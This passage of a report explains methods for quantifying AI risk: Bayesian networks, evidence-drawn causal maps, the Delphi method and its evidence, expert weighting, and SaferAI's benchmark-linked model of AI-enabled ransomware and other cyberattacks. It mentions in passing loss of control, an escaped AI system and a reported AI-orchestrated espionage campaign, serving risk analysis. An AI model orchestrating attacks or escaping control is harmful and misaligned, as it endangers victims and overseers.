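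Chin acknowledges that the paper analyses the six risks independently and that real risks are more connected. For example, an AI race could lead an authoritarian regime to use AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The paper also gives only one scenario per risk. These simplifications make the pathways easier to read than MTAIR's map and better at showing where a safeguard could go, but they would need links between the risks to form an interaction map.

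### Turning a map into a Bayesian network

An analyst can get probabilities from either kind of map by turning it into a Bayesian network. Each node becomes a variable with a fixed set of possible values, such as yes or no, and gets a table showing the probability of each value for every combination of its direct causes' values.

Take four invented events within five years. A race between AI developers (R) raises the chance that one of them releases a poorly tested model (W) and the chance that someone steals a model (S). Either of these can lead to a serious AI-enabled attack (H). The chance of a race is 50%. A poorly tested release has a 40% chance with a race and 10% without, and theft has a 30% chance with a race and 10% without. The attack has two direct causes, so its table has four rows:

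| Poorly tested release | Theft | Chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% |

The probability of any complete future is the product of one entry from each table:

P(R, W, S, H) = P(R) × P(W|R) × P(S|R) × P(H|W, S).

The future in which all four events happen has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%. The probabilities of all the futures with an attack add up to 8.4%. The risk of an attack is 12% with a race and 5% without one. The same probabilities can also be used to infer causes from outcomes, so an analyst who learned only that an attack had happened would raise the probability of a race from 50% to 72%.

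The network needs nine probabilities, while a full list of combinations of four events would need 15. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption. There is no arrow between testing and theft, so once the analyst knows whether there is a race, learning that a release was poorly tested does not change the estimated probability of theft. That would be wrong if some developers are careless about both testing and security.

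A node with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, because each cause doubles the number of combinations. Five causes need 32 and ten need 1,024. Few experts could give 32 considered answers about one event, particularly for combinations that have never occurred. To need fewer probabilities, analysts can group several causes under an intermediate node, or use a formula that assumes each cause acts separately. The usual formula, the "noisy-OR", needs only six numbers for five causes, one for each cause and one for the chance that the event happens without any of them. But in the example it would put the risk with both causes at 27% instead of 40%, because it leaves out the extra danger from the two occurring together, which may be what the analyst wanted to study.

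Loops cause a different problem, because the multiplication works only if the events can be ordered so that causes come before effects. Suppose a company tests its models thoroughly if and only if there has been an incident, and an incident happens if and only if the company has not tested thoroughly. Each rule makes sense alone, but no set of yes-or-no answers satisfies both. The solution is to unroll the loop over time, so that incidents in one year affect testing in the next, which affects incidents the year after. Five factors followed for ten years become 50 nodes, though the same tables can often serve for every year. Deleting one of the arrows is less work, but it also removes the feedback. MTAIR's map has no loops. It represents society's ability to react to problems mainly through a module on correcting course, with no repeated cycle of incidents and responses.

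The meaning of the arrows also matters here because, as in the theft example at the start, preventing one event makes another less likely only if the first causes the second. A network built from MTAIR's arrows could therefore update probabilities correctly and still mislead someone choosing a policy, unless the analyst first separated the causal arrows from the others.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for rare disasters because, unlike regressions, they do not need a history of such disasters, and because experts can give ranges instead of single figures. Ranges help show which disagreements matter. If experts put the last row of the attack table anywhere from 20% to 60%, the overall risk moves only between 7% and 10%, because the two causes rarely occur together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds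 that analysts can update experts' initial estimates with new evidence, such as model evaluation results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this with AI benchmark scores, which also capture some of the dependence between steps in an attack.

But the entries for the catastrophe itself are still judgements, because there is no history to base them on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their main parameters as contested.

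### Drawing arrows from published evidence

A critic could say that all these arrows are opinions and that the network only makes them look like findings. One answer is to draw an arrow only where a published study supports it. *Re-framing the threat of global warming* (Richards, Lupton and Allwood, 2021) does this for the routes by which climate change could cause food shortages and then societal collapse.

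No modern society has collapsed in the sense they meant, so they looked for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration, which accompany collapse. They searched about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards and dealt mainly with the pathway. Nine were about starvation, 20 about conflict and 12 about emigration.

The researchers drew a causal diagram for each study, with about 950 variables and 1,150 links in all, and then merged these into one diagram with 39 variables and 105 links. They grouped drought and crop disease, for instance, under environmental risk factors. A thicker arrow combined more of the studies' links, and its colour indicated the kind of evidence: computer models, statistics, interviews and surveys, or case studies. The colours show that the evidence for the link between food insecurity and conflict comes mostly from statistics, while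 the evidence for the link to migration comes mostly from interviews. The merged diagram contains about 32,000 feedback loops, far more than a group could find at a whiteboard.

The method still depends on opinion, though at a different stage. Richards and colleagues decided which variables to merge, and where studies disagreed about a relationship, they adopted the version with the most support, so the final diagram does not show the dispute. The thickness of an arrow can also mislead, because it reflects how much attention a link has received, which may have little to do with how strong the link is. A single result can also thicken several arrows. When a study linked international food prices directly to conflict, they routed the link through national prices, access to food and food insecurity, which thickened four arrows. However, they kept records of each stage of their work, so a critic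 can trace an arrow back to its studies, which is impossible with most maps drawn in a workshop.

The researchers found no study connecting starvation, conflict or emigration to collapse itself, so they had no evidence for the last step to catastrophe. This kind of diagram also cannot show how quickly effects build up. A later study, *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality*, uses the *Limits to Growth* model to examine deaths from food shortages under runaway warming.

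Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk, so experts rely on best guesses. Climate researchers can compare decades of droughts, prices and wars across many countries, whereas several of the nodes in MTAIR's map are hard to observe at all. The MTAIR team wrote that there was scant empirical evidence of mesa-optimization, so a map drawn only from published data might have left out that whole branch.

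AI studies also go out of date faster. Chin cites one review which found that the literature did not support the claim that public language models significantly increase biological risk, and another study which found that recent models can give significant guidance to people trying to make biological weapons. Under the rule Richards and colleagues used, the view with more supporting papers would prevail. But the two may have described different models. If so, both could be right, and only the newer finding would matter for a decision today. Anyone adapting the method to AI would have to record which system each study tested and remove old evidence as systems change.

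A partial version is still possible. In the diagrams for individual studies, Richards and colleagues coloured a link grey if the study suggested it but did not support it in the main analysis. An analyst could redraw Chin's biological pathway in the same way, with one colour for links supported by experiments on whether AI helps people carry out laboratory tasks, another for links supported by historical cases such as the anthrax letters, and grey for the rest. Most of the links between the six risks would probably be grey, and the analyst would still have to ask experts about those.

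## The first Delphi study and the evidence on whether Delphi works

Senior or confident people can sway a group that meets to estimate probabilities, just as they can when a group draws a causal map. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect a group's knowledge without having its members meet. The mathematician Olaf Helmer built on an earlier RAND study of how well experts predict events, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

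### Seven experts and a Soviet attack

The first study took place in 1951, and RAND kept it secret for about ten years. Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey wanted to know how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. They asked four economists, a specialist in the physical vulnerability of targets, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

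The panel answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Mukherjee (2017) recounts in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* that each expert received data on production, budgets and the location of targets. Between rounds, the organisers also passed on information that one expert had asked for and considerations that others had raised, but they tried to hide the experts' conclusions from one another. The first Delphi study therefore relied mainly on exchanging reasons, whereas many later ones sent panellists little more than an average.

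The answers moved a long way:

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First questionnaire | 50 bombs | 200 | 5,000 |
| Fifth questionnaire | 167 bombs | 276 | 360 |

The highest answer was 100 times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody can say whether the panel also got closer to the truth, because the attack never happened. If the Soviet Union would have needed 600 bombs, for example, the right answer was within the first round's range but outside the last round's. Mukherjee adds that the experts could have talked to each other in the weeks between questionnaires, and that they could all have settled on a wrong figure.

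### How a Delphi study runs

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four defining features of Delphi. The first is anonymity. Panellists answer in private and do not learn who gave which answer, so they can judge an argument without knowing whether a famous professor or a new graduate made it. The second is repetition over several rounds, which lets people change their minds without losing face. The third is controlled feedback, in which a facilitator tells the panel between rounds what its members answered. This gives quiet members as much space as talkative ones, but it also gives the facilitator power over what everyone reads. The fourth is that the group's answer is a statistic, usually the mean or median of the last round, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement.

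In the first round of the classic procedure, panellists answer open questions about which issues matter. The facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire that asks for numbers. After each later round, the panel sees the median and the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), described a version with four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. Anyone whose answer fell outside the quartiles had to defend or reconsider it.

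Suppose seven panellists estimate the chance that someone steals an advanced AI model from its developer within five years, and they answer 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 70%. The median is 20% and the quartiles are 10% and 40%. The facilitator asks the two panellists outside that range, at 5% and 70%, for their reasons, shares those reasons anonymously with the panel, and invites everyone to answer again.

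Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20 panellists with different specialities, though the evidence on size is thin. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear link between panel size and accuracy. Variety of expertise matters, as it does in causal mapping. A panel on AI-assisted biological attacks would need people who know how laboratories work as well as people who know what language models can do.

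The wording of the questions can matter more than the choice of panel. In an American survey in 1940, 96% of respondents said that they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it to the extent of letting radicals hold meetings and express their views. Panellists could read "loss of control" of an AI system in different ways, as researchers did with "mesa-optimizer" in the MTAIR project. The bomb study asked about cutting munitions output, but heise online describes its question as how many bombs could destroy the USA, which is a much larger task.

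Facilitators can also ask for probabilities in ways that expose mistakes. For example, they can ask separately for the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't, which should add up to 100%. Most people's answers do, but when researchers split the possibilities into more outcomes, only one of which could occur, more people gave probabilities that added up to over 100%. Rowe and Wright suggest showing panellists such inconsistencies and letting them decide which figure to change.

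They also advise asking for frequencies where possible. In one experiment, students were overconfident when they gave the probability that each of their quiz answers was right, but accurate when they estimated how many they had got right in total. There may be no similar past cases of an AI catastrophe to count. A facilitator would then have to ask for the probability of a single event, which is the kind of judgement in which people are most often overconfident.

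### Why reasons help more than averages

An average shows a panellist what the others think but gives no reason to think they are right. Suppose the facilitator of the theft panel sends round only the median of 20%, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The answers now range from 12.5% to 45%. The spread has halved and the median is still 20%, but the panel has learned nothing new about the question.

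But perhaps the panellist at 70% once investigated a break-in at a developer and knows how the thieves got past controls that the other six trust. If she explains this, the others may raise their estimates, and the median might climb to 45%. The answers could easily end up further apart than in the averages-only panel, because people will disagree about how much her case proves, but the final figure would reflect what she knows. If she had seen only averages, she would probably have taken being so far from the others as a sign that she was wrong.

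Rowe and Wright (1996) tested this difference. Some panellists answered again without feedback, some saw means and medians, and some saw the others' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to move them towards the right answer. The bigger changes in the other two groups did not tend to bring people closer to it.

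Sharing reasons can also mislead a panel, since a fluent but mistaken argument may persuade more people than a clumsy correct one. This is more likely in the nominal group technique, a close relative of Delphi, because members discuss their estimates aloud before answering privately again. Discussion gives them more chance to clarify what they mean, but it also brings back the influence of confident speakers. Of the comparisons that Rowe and Wright collected, two found the technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference and one found Delphi more accurate.

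### When to stop

Facilitators often fix the number of rounds in advance. They can instead stop when the answers agree closely enough, for instance when the gap between the upper and lower quartiles falls below some limit, or when the answers stop changing between rounds.

The last rule, stability, is the classic one, and it does not require agreement. A panel in which four people stay near 5% and three near 60% is stable, and another round would only put pressure on the smaller group. Rowe and Wright warn against using extra rounds to force consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. For a disputed risk, the study's result is the two positions and the reasons for them. A median near 5% would hide that three of the seven panellists think the event more likely than not.

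Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers converged mainly between the first and second rounds. Later studies differ on when accuracy peaks. One found that it improved up to the fourth round, and another found that it improved up to the third and then declined. Rowe and Wright conclude that three structured rounds are generally enough. Panellists also drop out after each round, and if the busiest experts leave first, the final median may shift even though nobody has changed their mind.

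In a real-time Delphi, panellists log in to a website, see the current median and the comments so far, and can revise their answers at any point before a deadline, instead of answering in rounds. This can save weeks, which matters if an AI company has to decide soon whether to release a model. But unlike in the older version, somebody who logs in on the last day sees an established median before forming a view, so a few early answers may shape all the later ones. An organiser can reduce this effect by hiding the summary until each person has given a first estimate. Panellists also have to return to the site, because if they log in only once, they are in effect answering an ordinary survey.

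### Whether the final answer is more accurate

The first thing Delphi researchers noticed was that participants' answers converged, but convergence doesn't necessarily mean that the method worked. Dayé (2018), in a history of the method at RAND, argues that researchers using the form of Delphi most common today aren't justified in treating convergence as consensus, let alone as truth. People may move towards the median because they have learned something, dislike standing out, or want to finish the questionnaire.

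Convergence could plausibly make a panel more accurate if knowledgeable panellists keep their estimates while less knowledgeable ones move towards the average, because the average then moves towards the better-informed members. Suppose three experts correctly answer 100 and four novices answer 40. The mean is 66. If each novice moves halfway to it, the mean rises to 73, and it keeps rising if they do the same in later rounds. In Rowe and Wright's experiment, the more accurate panellists did change their answers less. But the average would also move towards inaccurate panellists if they were the ones who held firm. If confidence decides who holds firm, the group improves only when the confident members are also the knowledgeable ones.

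The main collection of evidence is Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. They compared Delphi groups with ordinary discussion groups and with the averaged answers of people who never interacted.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged individuals | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Discussion groups | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

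Most of the 12 studies in which Delphi beat averaged individuals support it only weakly or under some conditions. Five studies found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, though two of them may have analysed the same data. Another five found Delphi better only more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant. The remaining two found it better only under some conditions. Counting studies also ignores how much better each panel did, and Rowe and Wright say that the differences are not always large enough to justify the time and cost.

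Some of the improvement may come from answering more than once. In two studies, people who gave new estimates each round without seeing any feedback did as well as the Delphi panellists or better. The feedback in such experiments usually consisted only of averages, so the result is stronger evidence against that form of Delphi than against one in which panellists exchange reasons.

Most of the experiments used students, and many used almanac questions, which have a known answer that few people remember, such as the diameter of Jupiter. In 1968 Dalkey gave almanac questions to students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and he reported in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that face-to-face discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not. Researchers can score almanac answers immediately, but they learn little from them about how experts forecast events in their own field. Rowe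 and Wright compare the practice to testing whether dogs are faster than cats by racing a Pekinese.

A few studies came closer to real forecasting. One asked students to predict the winning margins in college football, and Delphi improved their forecasts more for a game they knew well than for one they knew little about. Another used panels of computing company staff and naval personnel, and each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. The company's 11-member panel also estimated demand for the company's courses, and came close to the known answer within three rounds, according to Mukherjee.

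Two further results raise doubts about using Delphi for catastrophic risk. In one comparison with discussion groups, Delphi did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, though this may be because the forecasts were harder. In another experiment, the rounds made panels better at predicting when an event would happen but no better at predicting whether it would, which is normally the more important question about an AI catastrophe. Each result comes from a single study, and the whole literature is small. In *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, J. Scott Armstrong noted that there were few validation studies and that researchers often failed to describe the relevant conditions.

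### Judging a forecast after 30 years

Almost all of this evidence concerns answers that researchers could check within days or months. A panel on AI risks may have to look decades ahead, and even a good long-term record can be hard to interpret. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel predicted whether each of 18 mental health care scenarios would come true within 30 years, and got 14 right.

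Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get 14 or more right about 1.5% of the time, so luck of that kind is an unlikely explanation. But doing better than a coin is a low standard. If 13 of the 18 scenarios had described changes that never happened, someone who always predicted no change would have got 13 right. A better comparison would be with similar experts who answered once and saw no feedback, because only that would show what the Delphi rounds had added.

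Mental health care is also an easier subject than AI catastrophe, because its experts have watched earlier reforms succeed and fail. And calling a scenario correctly only requires being right about whether it happens. A panel that gives a catastrophe a 2% chance would probably be right that it won't happen even if the true chance were 10%, but the two figures could justify very different precautions.

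### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND itself published the harshest criticism of the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi by the standards psychologists apply to tests and experiments, and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended that researchers replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps when they want an informal way to prompt ideas.

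In the book version, *Delphi Critique* (1975), Sackman argues that organisers had no consistent way of deciding who counted as an expert, so nobody could repeat a study with an equivalent panel. He also argues that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, and that organisers presented raw opinion as if it were systematic prediction. He attributes the apparent consensus to group suggestion, because organisers told participants in each round where the majority stood and invited the rest to reconsider. Sackman acknowledges that he had not systematically compared Delphi with its rivals, which weakens his recommendation to replace it.

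Two replies to Sackman appeared in 1975. Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi*, answered that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to reach considered judgements where scientific data do not exist. That describes many Delphi studies fairly, but it gives up the claim that a panel's numbers are accurate, which an AI company needs if it uses those numbers to decide on a release. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many studies were badly run but warned against blaming the method for its poor applications. However, an organiser can explain away any failure as a poor application unless the rules for a good one are set beforehand.

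Later experiments support each side on different points. Delphi did better than ordinary discussion in most of the studies that compared them, contrary to what Sackman's verdict would suggest. His charge of group suggestion has held up well for panels that receive only averages. The evidence on expertise is mixed. The panels of computing staff and naval personnel did better in their own fields, but Rowe and Wright also cite broader research in which experts were more useful for judging present conditions than for predicting change. A biosecurity specialist may therefore be a better source on how hard a laboratory step is today than on whether AI will make it easy within five years.

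### Weighting experts by their record

Rowe and Wright recommend weighting all panellists equally, even if some are better than others, because organisers rarely know who the better ones are. Asking panellists to rate their own expertise does not solve this problem, because although some studies found that these ratings had a little value, several found no relationship with accuracy.

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a way of measuring it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His "classical model", named for its resemblance to classical statistical testing, gives each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. Experts usually answer these without Delphi rounds, though an analyst could use their scores to weight a Delphi panel's final estimates.

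For each question the expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst measures how far the expert's actual results differ from this pattern:

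D = Σ s × ln(s / p),

where s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that someone whose stated chances were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck. To find it, the analyst multiplies D by twice the number of questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

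Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave enormously wide ranges. The model therefore also scores how informative the ranges are, meaning how tightly they concentrate the probability compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Here are three invented experts after 20 questions:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness (assumed) | Share of weight |
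|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 52% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | almost 0 |

C was 90% sure of ranges that turned out to be wrong half the time, and so gets almost no weight despite giving the narrowest ranges. B missed slightly more often than expected, which could easily be bad luck, and B's narrower ranges compensate for it. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' probability distributions for the real question. A Delphi panel that weighted the experts equally would have given C a third of the total weight.

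Researchers have tested the model by calculating weights from some of the questions with known answers and scoring the experts' combined answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in most of these tests, but by less than when researchers use the same questions to calculate the weights and score the answers.

It is hard to find suitable questions for scoring people's judgement about an unprecedented event. The questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real one, but there are no past AI takeovers to ask about. An analyst could ask how a forthcoming model will perform on a test of dangerous capabilities, or how many security incidents developers will report next year. The answers to questions about AI progress do become known, and forecasters have often underestimated that progress, so scores on them might at least identify people who anticipate new capabilities well.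 That skill may have little to do with judging how governments would respond to an escaped system.

Estimates of small probabilities are also hard to check against events. Suppose one expert says that each of 20 unrelated accidents has a 1% chance of happening this year, and another says 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, so a year of observation will probably not show which expert is right. The list would need about 300 possible accidents to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, again assuming the first expert is right. Analysts of catastrophic risk care about differences of this size but will seldom have 300 comparable cases. Where they do, Rowe and Wright point out, they may be better off putting the data into a statistical model than asking experts.

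## A Delphi study inside a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cybercrime is one of the few areas of AI risk where analysts have comparable cases to count. Criminals attack companies every day, and security firms publish figures on ransom payments and recovery costs. But most of these figures come from attacks by people who had little help from AI, so they don't show how much damage the same people would do with a more capable model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, took starting figures from past attacks and used a Delphi study to ask experts how AI would change them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full method.

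The team measured harm as expected economic damage per year, in US dollars, and set no threshold for catastrophe. It built nine models of different kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best cyber unit. Few of these attacks would be catastrophic individually, but the study is relevant here because Murray and colleagues want to apply the same method to risks from biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

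### Four factors and a benchmark score

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand payment. The team assumed that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

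The team checked this figure against outside data. Ransoms make up about $20 million of the total, and scaling that up to all comparable criminals gives about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransom payments worldwide totalled $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, although the scaling relies on the team's own estimate of the number of such criminals.

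Murray and colleagues also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to him. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read the model carefully, but he could still have missed mistakes he shared with the team.

AI could raise any of the four factors, and small increases in each add up to a large one. Here is an invented example in which AI multiplies every factor by 1.5:

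| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $101 million |

The damage is about five times as high, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.06. Someone who looked only at the chance of success would see a rise of two percentage points. Errors multiply in the same way, so a panel that overestimated every factor by 50% would overestimate the damage by a factor of about five.

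The team linked the factors in a Bayesian network that takes benchmark scores as inputs. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which the team ranked by the fastest human team's solving time. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An analyst enters how far up each list an AI system can get, and the network returns a probability distribution for each factor and for the total damage.

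The network has no arrows between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although a more profitable crime should attract more criminals. This omission pushes the estimate down. The network also leaves out the response of defenders, who would probably spend more on security after heavy losses, and this pushes the estimate up. To add the missing links, the team would have had to ask the experts for still more numbers. The defenders' response is also a feedback loop, which the team would have had to model as a series of time steps.

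New kinds of attack are harder still to include. If nobody carries out an attack today, its baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying that by any factor still gives zero, which is not a useful forecast. The team favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, which is sensible for the next 12 months but less so for catastrophic risks.

### Two hundred numbers per expert

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot by some of the same researchers, linked Cybench tasks to a single factor.

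The team had split the chance of success and the damage into parts, giving ten factors in all. The experts had to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task, and every easier one, more than nine times out of ten, but would usually fail on harder ones. They then estimated each factor, assuming criminals had full access to that system. Every expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty.

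Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. That makes 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. According to Murray and colleagues, a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

After the first round, the experts discussed their estimates in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. They then answered again on their own. SaferAI calls this a modified Delphi study, but the live discussion makes it closer to the nominal group technique.

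The experts' reasons are in some ways more informative than their numbers. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups, because the main barriers are gaining acceptance from an established criminal network and having a reputation that victims take seriously. Others expected newcomers to work alone, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. When estimating the number of attempts, some experts stressed that AI could automate the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. A hacking benchmark can help estimate how much of the technical work AI could do, but it provides little evidence about the other factors.

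The team combined the answers by fitting a probability distribution to every estimate and running a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the simulation selected one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Each run used only one expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts.

Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with 100 attempts each, and another expects 40 groups with 400 each. They expect 1,000 and 16,000 attacks, an average of 8,500. If the computer mixed their answers, half of its runs would combine one expert's number of groups with the other's number of attempts, a scenario neither expert believed in. Those runs would each give 4,000 attacks, and the overall average would fall to 6,250.

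### Where the panel disagreed

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

This is partly arithmetic, since an expert can multiply the chance of success by at most about 1.7 if an attack step already succeeds 60% of the time, but could multiply the number of groups by ten. The growing spread probably also reflects real uncertainty, since nobody had seen criminals use AI systems that could solve the hardest tasks.

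A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. SaferAI's researchers treat this as an oddity too, but it would be reasonable if the expert thought the factor depended on trust between criminals rather than technical skill.

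The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They show how much experts allow for disagreement, but do not directly measure accuracy. The panellist in the earlier example who knew about a break-in would score badly because she was confident and far from the average, even though she had good reason to be.

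### Uplift in seven of the nine models

Repeating this work for the other eight models would have been slow and expensive, so the team used LLM estimators, which are large language models prompted to answer as expert panellists. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the answers. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

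With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, which the LLM estimators attributed to AI's ability to write personalised emails. Expected damage rose further when the team assumed an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

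The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where current AI reduced the modelled damage. The LLM estimators' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The SaferAI report also attributes the reduction to the estimators' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. This lowers the average even if the best guess does not fall.

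An invented example shows how. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 groups but could be anywhere from 5 to 45, which gives a mean of 15. If an LLM estimator's forecast is that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the mean becomes 11. The number of attackers in the model then falls by more than a quarter, even though the forecast was for an increase.

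The espionage result also fits poorly with events. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first known AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign, which Murray and colleagues cite as a sign that AI is already increasing cyber risk. One campaign does not show whether average damage has risen, but it makes a general fall harder to believe.

SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the wide range of their results supports this advice. For ransomware attacks that use current AI against smaller companies, the LLM estimators' answers implied a most likely annual damage of about $103 million, with a 5% chance of less than $9 million and a 5% chance of more than $1.7 billion. The researchers think the models can still help compare risks, for example to decide which to deal with first. These comparisons also require caution, because an error that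 reverses the direction of the result in some models could change the ranking.

Expected damage is also an awkward measure for catastrophic risk. A 1% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster adds $100 million a year to expected damage, about the same as the baseline for ransomware against smaller companies, but most governments would treat the two very differently. The team asked experts about average damage per attack, acknowledged that this probably misses rare and extreme losses, and recommended modelling those separately.

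### Comparing people with LLM estimators

The ransomware model is the only one that both the nine experts and the LLM estimators completed. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and 15% at most, but the LLM estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total damage than the LLM estimators did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

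Moderate differences in quantities can produce a gap like this. If an LLM estimator's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the experts', its total will be one eighth of theirs, even if it agrees with them exactly on the chance of success. Close agreement on probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the LLM estimators could replace the panel.

The LLM estimators also varied less among themselves. The experts' uncertainty about the total grew as they imagined more capable AI, while the LLM estimators' uncertainty showed no clear trend. The LLM estimators sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which is inconsistent because, according to the instructions, such a system could also solve all the easier ones. The experts may have avoided this mistake partly because they saw all five tasks side by side.

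Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study in *Scalable Delphi*, with panels of five LLM estimators based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report, so the work is not fully independent. Across this and two other expert studies, they found agreement on most quantities and the largest gaps on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, which matches SaferAI's experience.

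Lorenz and Fritz traced one consistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, which did not make clear what the panellists should assume had already happened. That assumption can change an estimate a great deal. If, for illustration, a fifth of attacks reach their last stage and 90% of those succeed there, the chance of success at the last stage is 90% for attacks that get that far, but 18% for all attacks. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and reran the LLM panels, which then gave consistent answers. Reconvening nine specialists would have taken much longer.

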